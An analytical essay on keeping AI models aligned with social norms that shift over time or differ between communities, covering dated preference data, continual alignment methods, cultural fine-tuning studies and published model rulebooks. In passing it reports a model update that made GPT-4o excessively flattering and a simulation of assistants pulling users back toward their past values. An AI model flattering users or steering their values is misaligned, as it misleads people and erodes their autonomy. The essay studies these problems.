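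Averaging over many people's judgements helps show whether a norm has changed. If people are equally careless every year, their careless answers move each year's split towards 50/50 by about the same amount, so a clear difference between years still suggests a real change. But this method needs many judgements on the same question in each year, and preference data mostly consist of single judgements on different questions.

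### Whether public data record dates

Discounting also requires a date for every judgement, and only some public collections include them. Arena, a website where visitors vote on pairs of chatbot answers, released 33,000 timestamped conversations from April to June 2023. A copy of the PRISM collection on the data-sharing site Hugging Face gives dates and times in November 2023. The documentation of PyTorch, a programming library, lists columns for the chosen and rejected answers in a standard version of Anthropic's helpfulness data, but mentions no date. Son and colleagues assigned random dates to Anthropic's harmlessness data for their test.

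The dated collections also cover too little time. Even a norm that moves 3 points a year would move less than one point in three months. Combining collections from different years would cover a longer period but bring in other changes. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes 140,000 conversations that the same website collected between April and July 2025. Models' scores shifted over time, partly because a redesigned page let people continue a conversation after voting. The mix of questions had also changed. A developer who compared these votes with those from 2023 couldn't easily tell whether a difference came from a changed norm, the redesigned page or the different questions.

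### Keeping old lessons while learning new ones

A developer with good recent judgements could train the model further on them, but the model may then lose behaviour that nobody wanted to change. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) and *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) warn that further fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data are harmless.

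Continual alignment means training a model on current preferences while keeping its earlier good behaviour. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning, expresses this aim as minimising the model's error on current preferences plus a penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour. If the penalty is heavy, the model keeps its outdated norms, but if it is light, the model may lose its safeguards. Some methods also use a memory of past preferences.

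A method from Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LifeAlign*, protects earlier training in three ways:

- It multiplies each penalty by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model already gives to the chosen answer. The factor is 0.81 when p is 0.1 and only 0.01 when p is 0.9, so training concentrates on what the model gets wrong.
- It stores a fifth of the comparisons from each stage of training and mixes them into later stages.
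- It compares the latest change in the model's weights with the changes from earlier stages, and halves the part that runs along the same directions.

Li and colleagues used LifeAlign to train a small Qwen model on six datasets in turn, including ones for following instructions, harmlessness and truthfulness. An AI judge gave the model an average of 57.4 out of 100 across all six, compared with 39.7 after plain training in the same order and 57.0 after training on everything at once. As training went on, scores on earlier datasets rose by an average of 1.3 points with LifeAlign and fell by 9.2 with plain training.

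However, the six datasets teach different skills and values, and none is a later version of another. If one stage reversed a norm from an earlier stage, LifeAlign's protections would probably hinder the update. The stored comparisons would still favour the old answer. Once the model had learned the new answer, it would give the old one a low probability, so the first rule would apply nearly the full penalty and push the model back towards the old answer. A weight change that exactly undid an earlier one would lie entirely along the old directions, and LifeAlign would apply only half of it. The test would also count the loss of the outdated answer as forgetting.

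Chen and colleagues distinguish forgetting, in which good behaviour decays, from conflict, in which two norms can't both be followed. Replacing an outdated norm is a case of conflict, but they find that most methods deal only with forgetting and that no dedicated benchmark contains conflicting norms.

### An outdated norm or a safeguard

Suppose older judges wanted an assistant to refuse when someone asks how to read a partner's private messages, and newer judges prefer an answer that explains how. Couples may now expect less privacy from each other, or the newer judges may just like answers that do what the user asks. As in the paternity example, recent choices contradict older ones, but the developer should probably follow the recent judges in that case and perhaps not in this one.

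A judgement's age doesn't distinguish the two cases. In Son and colleagues' third test, the preferences happened to move from helpfulness to safety. If they had moved the other way, the same formula would have given less weight to the safety judgements.

Chen and colleagues suggest storing safety constraints in a frozen part of the model and updating other preferences in a small added part. That would protect the constraints, but somebody would first have to decide which norms count as safety constraints, and that decision can go out of date. For example, a developer in the 1990s might well have frozen a rule against discussing homosexuality with teenagers.

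Dated facts rarely pose this problem. Once a chancellor's departure is on record, nobody has a reason to keep the old name as a precaution.

### Assistants that influence their users

An assistant that learned continuously from its user would not need to wait for a new dataset. In the simulation by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, each assistant's estimate is a running average of its user's past values. If the estimate moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values at each step, each observation counts 1 − λ times as much as the next one, so a λ of 0.1 gives a discount factor of 0.9.

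If the user's values move steadily, the assistant ends up 1/λ steps behind them. The assistant also pulls the user back towards its estimate. When a user's values move a fraction w of the way towards current conditions and a fraction α of the way towards the estimate at each step, a steady change in conditions leaves the user (1 + α/λ)/w steps behind. The next table gives this lag for a single user with w at 0.05, the default in the simulations.

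| Assistant's pull on the user (α) | Assistant's update fraction (λ) | User behind conditions | Assistant behind user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 20 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 100 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 36 steps | 2 steps |

The pull increases the user's lag fivefold in the first three rows, but the gap between assistant and user stays at ten steps. A developer who checked only how well assistants matched their users would not notice the increase in lag. Neither would the users, who in this model rely on an assistant according to how closely it matches them.

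The delay could also spread to society as a whole. In one extension, conditions move towards the population's average values. If conditions close 5% of the gap at each step, society changes at half the speed that outside pressures alone would produce. With α and λ both at 0.1, it changes at a third of that speed.

Tomašev and colleagues also tried weakening the pull after a sudden change, while the user was still adapting. But the assistant's estimate stayed near the old values and drew the user back toward them once the pull returned. Speeding up the assistant's learning at the same time largely prevented this. Both adjustments depend on the distance between a user's values and current conditions, which a real assistant could only infer from indirect signs.

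A simulation like this can show what follows from its assumptions, such as that faster updating offsets a stronger pull, but not how strong the pull is in real life or whether a step corresponds to a day or a year. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. This is evidence that assistants can change minds, but the AI in that experiment was arguing against a belief, not holding people to their earlier values. The simulated population also never ages, so the model leaves out generational replacement.

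The model also assumes that current conditions are always the right thing to adapt to. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish useful change from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights protections. When change is harmful, an assistant that held people to their earlier values might protect them. Measuring the pull itself would require records of the same people and their assistants over a long period. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) calls for such data so that safety tests can follow changes in people's preferences and behaviour.

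## Norms that differ between communities and are disputed within them

Retraining, editing and discounting old judgements all move a model towards a newer norm, so the developer has to know what that norm is. There may be more than one candidate, because communities can change in opposite directions and people within one community can disagree about whether the norm has changed.

### When opposite changes cancel out

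Suppose a country consists of two groups of equal size. In one, the share who accept some behaviour rises from 40% to 60%, while in the other it falls from 60% to 40%. The national figure is 50% both times, so a pollster who didn't record each person's group would find no change, even by comparing the full distribution of answers.

A model that had learned the old figure for each group in this country and was never updated would now be 20 points wrong about both groups. It could still pass a national test, because its figure for the country as a whole would be exactly right.

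When the groups differ in size, a developer who updates a model using the national average can make its estimate for the smaller group worse. If the first group is 70% of the population, national acceptance rises from 46% to 54%. Raising the model's estimate for both groups by 8 points would bring it closer to the truth for the larger group, but would put it at 68% for the smaller group, where true acceptance had fallen to 40%.

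Norms in two countries can move in opposite directions while their average barely changes. In Jackson and Medvedev's figures, the share of people who think obedience is important in a child fell by 21 points in Australia and rose by 17 in Pakistan, so the simple average of the two fell by only 2.

Surveying each group separately would reveal such changes, but it takes many more respondents. Gallup's margin of error is about five points with 750 people. For a group that makes up a tenth of that sample, the margin would be about 16 points. The margin for the change in that group between two polls would be about 22 points, so the 20-point change in the example could go unnoticed. The pollster also has to choose the groups, and dividing people by party may miss a change that differs by age or religion.

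### Teaching one model the norms of many countries

To reflect differences in norms between countries, a developer could train a model on survey answers labelled by country. Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, tried this on GPT-2. They first tested several early models without this training by comparing the probabilities of opposite endings to a sentence, such as "In [country] getting a divorce is always justifiable" and "never justifiable". They then compared the results with average ratings of 19 topics in 55 countries from the World Values Survey.

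The models' scores matched the moral views of English speakers much better than those of people in particular countries. GPT-3's scores correlated at 0.85 with English speakers' ratings of 100 actions, but only at 0.41 with the country ratings. For rich Western countries, GPT-3 underestimated acceptance of homosexuality, divorce and sex before marriage, as one would expect from an outdated model. For other countries, it overestimated acceptance of abortion, casual sex and political violence, which is harder to explain by lag. Ramezani and Xu point out that English text about a country may come from outsiders, so a model could be learning what Americans think people elsewhere believe.

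They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences that each gave one survey respondent's country and opinion. The next table shows the World Values Survey correlations for each set of data they held out for testing. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2's correlation with the English speakers' ratings was 0.80.

| Kept out of training | Country norms, before | Country norms, after | English speakers' norms, after |
|---|---|---|---|
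| Some combinations of country and topic | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Whole countries | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Whole topics | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.70 |

Fine-tuning made the model much more accurate on country norms but somewhat less accurate on English-language ones. When Ramezani and Xu used a smaller Pew Research Center survey instead, the correlation for English-language norms fell further, to between 0.61 and 0.67.

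This doesn't show that a model has to give up one community's norms to learn another's. People everywhere judge most of the 100 actions alike, such as killing, so the survey answers did not contradict the English speakers' ratings. The loss may simply result from fine-tuning a very small model on narrow data. The study didn't include a test on unrelated sentences, which could have checked this. The prompts for the English ratings also named no country, so the loss was in the model's default judgments. A larger model might keep those defaults while learning the country norms. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a current model.

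The last row of the table matters more for updating. The fine-tuned model did fairly well on countries it had not trained on but much less well on new topics, so a developer could not count on similar gains for norms that surveys don't cover.

*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025), which uses the same two surveys, distinguishes topics that get similar ratings in every culture from those whose ratings range widely. A single target may be enough for topics in the first group, such as violence against other people, but topics in the second, such as divorce, may need a separate target for each culture.

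### Norms inside online communities

Ramezani and Xu acknowledge that their averages reduce all the variation within a country to a single number. Online communities are much smaller than countries, and their members leave dated records of what they approve of. *ValueScope* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) used these records to study 13 Reddit communities from 2019 to 2023.

Members of a community vote comments up or down, but a comment may get upvotes for its subject or timing rather than its tone. To separate these effects, the researchers had a language model rewrite each comment in five versions that differed in one respect, for example from very toxic to very supportive. Another model, trained on the community's real votes, predicted how each version would score. If the friendlier version of the same comment scores higher, the community probably values friendliness. Given two real comments,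 the second model picked the more popular one only 74% of the time.

The method detected a real case of two communities becoming less alike. In early 2021, some members of r/wallstreetbets, a rowdy forum about risky investments, set up r/wallstreetbetsnew because they found the original too toxic. The new forum then became more supportive and less humorous, while the original changed in the opposite direction on both. A developer who combined data from the two forums would have seen less change than occurred in either one.

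Rival communities' norms sometimes shift in the same direction. Both r/republican and r/democrats favoured humour and supportiveness more around the 2020 presidential election and less afterwards. A developer can't assume that a shift on one side of a political divide means an opposite shift on the other.

Park, Li and colleagues also found that norms changed more after 2021 in communities where members had reacted strongly that year but disagreed with one another. This pattern explained only 9% to 28% of the variation in how much norms changed, depending on the type of norm, so it is of limited use for deciding which norms to survey again.

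Users of r/wallstreetbets also wrote more politely, more formally and with fewer jokes when they posted in r/stocks, so knowing who someone is isn't enough to tell which norms apply to them.

All of this concerns tone in English-language forums. Votes show approval more directly than surveys of private opinion do, but they can't show whether people think it acceptable to miss a cousin's wedding.

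### Concepts that people keep disputing

Even within one community, people may agree on a value and disagree about what it requires. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some concepts, including democracy, social justice and art, give rise to endless disputes about their proper use that are not just the result of confusion. He imagined a sport in which teams play in different styles and nobody awards a title on points. Each team's supporters call their team the true champions, and they have real reasons to, since each style has its own merits.

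In Gallie's account, people who apply an essentially contested concept to something are praising it. The concept has several parts that people can weigh differently, and new circumstances can change what counts as an example. Each side knows that others use the word differently and defends its own use against theirs.

Many social norms rest on concepts that people interpret differently. Two people may agree that one should treat colleagues with respect but disagree about whether complimenting a colleague's appearance is respectful. Robin Hanson describes the same kind of argument in his account of how norms shift. Other norms, such as which hand to offer in greeting, don't depend on a deeper concept. Some long disputes also end once people notice that they mean different things by a word.

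People occasionally dispute even who holds an office. From January 2019, some governments recognised Juan Guaidó as president of Venezuela and others recognised Nicolás Maduro, so anyone keeping a database with one name per office would have had to choose between them. Disputes like this are much more common over norms.

### Finished changes and unfinished ones

When a norm has changed, even people who regret the change usually admit that it happened. A smoker who thinks office smoking bans are silly still knows that colleagues expect him to go outside. A model's advice that he could smoke at his desk would be out of date, whether or not the bans are a good idea.

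Same-sex marriage has been legal throughout the United States since June 2015. That is a fact, but whether people should approve of it is still disputed. A developer who labels approval "current" and disapproval "outdated" suggests that the argument is over and that those who disapprove have failed to keep up. Supporters may well be right, but then the reason to side with them is moral, and it would be just as good if their view were the older one. Treating an unfinished change as finished can also lead to a bad forecast, as the fall in support since 2022 showed.

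When people disagree about a norm, it would help to ask them what they think others expect, as well as what they think themselves. If both sides name the same expectation, the norm has probably changed. If they name different ones, there may be two norms in two communities, and an update that replaced one with the other would leave the model wrong about one of the communities.

### Reporting how opinion is divided

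A model can handle a disputed norm by describing the dispute. It could report that 65% of Americans support same-sex marriage, that support has fallen since 2022 and that the parties differ sharply. Anyone can check such an answer against a survey, and it leaves the judgement to the user. Ramezani and Xu favour this approach because they think nobody should use language models to prescribe ethics.

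Models' estimates of public opinion still miss much of the change in it, especially outside the West. The answer also depends on which population the model describes. Support for same-sex marriage is 65% among all Americans, 87% among Democrats and 37% among Republicans, and each figure would give the user a different idea of what is normal.

Reporting a norm isn't entirely neutral either, because telling people what others think can change what they do. If a report had told the Oregon landlords how many of their peers would rent to unmarried couples, it might have changed the norm, though probably for the better.

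For some questions, a spread of opinion is also the wrong kind of answer. The World Values Survey includes a question on whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, but someone who asks a chatbot about her husband's violence needs help, not the percentage of her compatriots who would excuse it. A spread of opinion also doesn't answer a request for a wedding speech, which the model can't write without adopting some view of what the guests will find acceptable.

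### Following the user's community

The guests' norms seem like the right ones for the wedding speech. If the speech offends everyone in the room, it doesn't help the speaker that most of the country would have laughed. If norms belong to groups, a model that follows the norms of the user's group isn't taking sides in a national dispute, just as a travel writer isn't when advising visitors to take off their shoes indoors.

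But the model has to work out which group that is, usually from very little information. Even if it guesses correctly that a user is a Republican, the chance that he supports same-sex marriage is better than one in three. Guessing from a name or a dialect would be less reliable and more insulting. People also belong to several communities at once, and the relevant one depends on the occasion, as with the investors who were rude on one forum and polite on another. Asking the user avoids most of these mistakes, though the user then has to answer an extra question.

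A model that correctly guesses a community's norm can still give bad advice. A teenager who asks whether she has to marry the man her parents chose may be asking because she doubts the norm, and repeating it would strengthen her family's side of the argument. The simulation by Tomašev and colleagues raises a similar worry that assistants might hold individuals to values they are leaving behind. Some community norms also harm people outside the community, who have no say in the conversation.

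### Letting the developer decide

At present, the companies that build the models choose between these approaches. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) serves a similar purpose for Anthropic's Claude, and says that it plays a crucial role in training.

The best argument for written rules is that a model always has some default, whether or not anyone chose it. When the default is in a public document, people can read it, object to it and compare it with what the model does. A company can also use its rules to protect people whom local majorities would not, and can still leave much of the decision to others. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI cites human autonomy and intellectual freedom as reasons for having models follow instructions from developers and users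 within its rules, even when some people might disagree with the result.

The current Model Spec, from 29 October 2026, combines all three approaches to some extent. As Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, it has new sections on using context such as past chats and on following social norms. Under the spec, models should approach questions objectively unless someone asks them to take a side. Most rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and OpenAI sets firm limits only where it thinks people need protection.

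The new guidance also limits what a model may decide for itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), quotes its warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose." On this view, a model should not conclude by itself that a disputed norm is disappearing and advise people accordingly. The warning applies to the model, though, and OpenAI still chooses the defaults.

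A rule to follow social norms also doesn't specify what those norms are. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the new default as following "relevant social norms", which leaves open whose norms are relevant and how recent they have to be. A model whose information about wedding etiquette is ten years old can follow a rule written in October 2026 and still give outdated advice.

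Stanczak and colleagues explain this kind of gap by comparing a developer's rules to an incomplete contract. No contract can cover every situation, so the parties rely on shared customs for the rest. A rule against "harmful bias", for example, depends on what people in a particular setting consider harmful. A model fills such gaps with the customs it learned in training, which may be out of date.

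Mowshowitz makes a related complaint that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. This makes them less useful for disputed norms, which are mostly difficult cases.

### What the date on a rulebook records

Both companies date and revise their documents, which therefore seem to provide the dated record that norms otherwise lack. The next table lists recent versions of the Model Spec. The last row comes from OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, and the other rows come from its *Model Release Notes*.

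| Version | Main changes | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | Principles for agents, new order of authority | Models were moving beyond chat |
| 27 October 2025 | Guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance | Supporting users' well-being |
| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 | Setting out how it builds products for teenagers |
| 18 August 2026 | Relationships with teenagers, false premises | Clarity, and removing guidance for older models |
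| 29 October 2026 | Five core values, defaults on social norms | More capable models taking more consequential actions |

None of these dates marks a change in what society accepts. On 18 December 2025, for example, OpenAI published its decision about teenagers. Public concern may have influenced that decision, and OpenAI says it used public input for the September 2025 version, but the date would be the same if opinion had shifted five years earlier or not at all.

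Anthropic's revision had a similar cause. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026), the company published its first constitution in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026, partly because Claude had struggled to apply the old guidelines to new situations. That would have been a reason to write better guidelines even if every norm had stayed the same.

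The dates also don't reliably show when a model's behaviour changed. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents, notes that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering even though OpenAI's rules prohibited this. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the October 2026 version.

A company could make its rules follow society more closely by asking people what they want. Stanczak and colleagues argue for this approach, which they call participatory alignment. They think no developer can specify a model's objectives completely, and they see the gaps as an opportunity to involve a wider range of people in filling them.

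In 2025, OpenAI asked people to rank four answers to each of a set of prompts. It then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, to see where the public disagreed with the company's rules. OpenAI notes that the Spec is "inherently underspecified" and that the result depends partly on which model interprets it.

Repeating the exercise every year with the same prompts would give a year-by-year record of how people want models to behave. The company would still have to decide whom to ask and what to do when they disagree. If it averaged everyone's rankings, opposite changes in two groups could again cancel out, so it would need to publish the results for each group.
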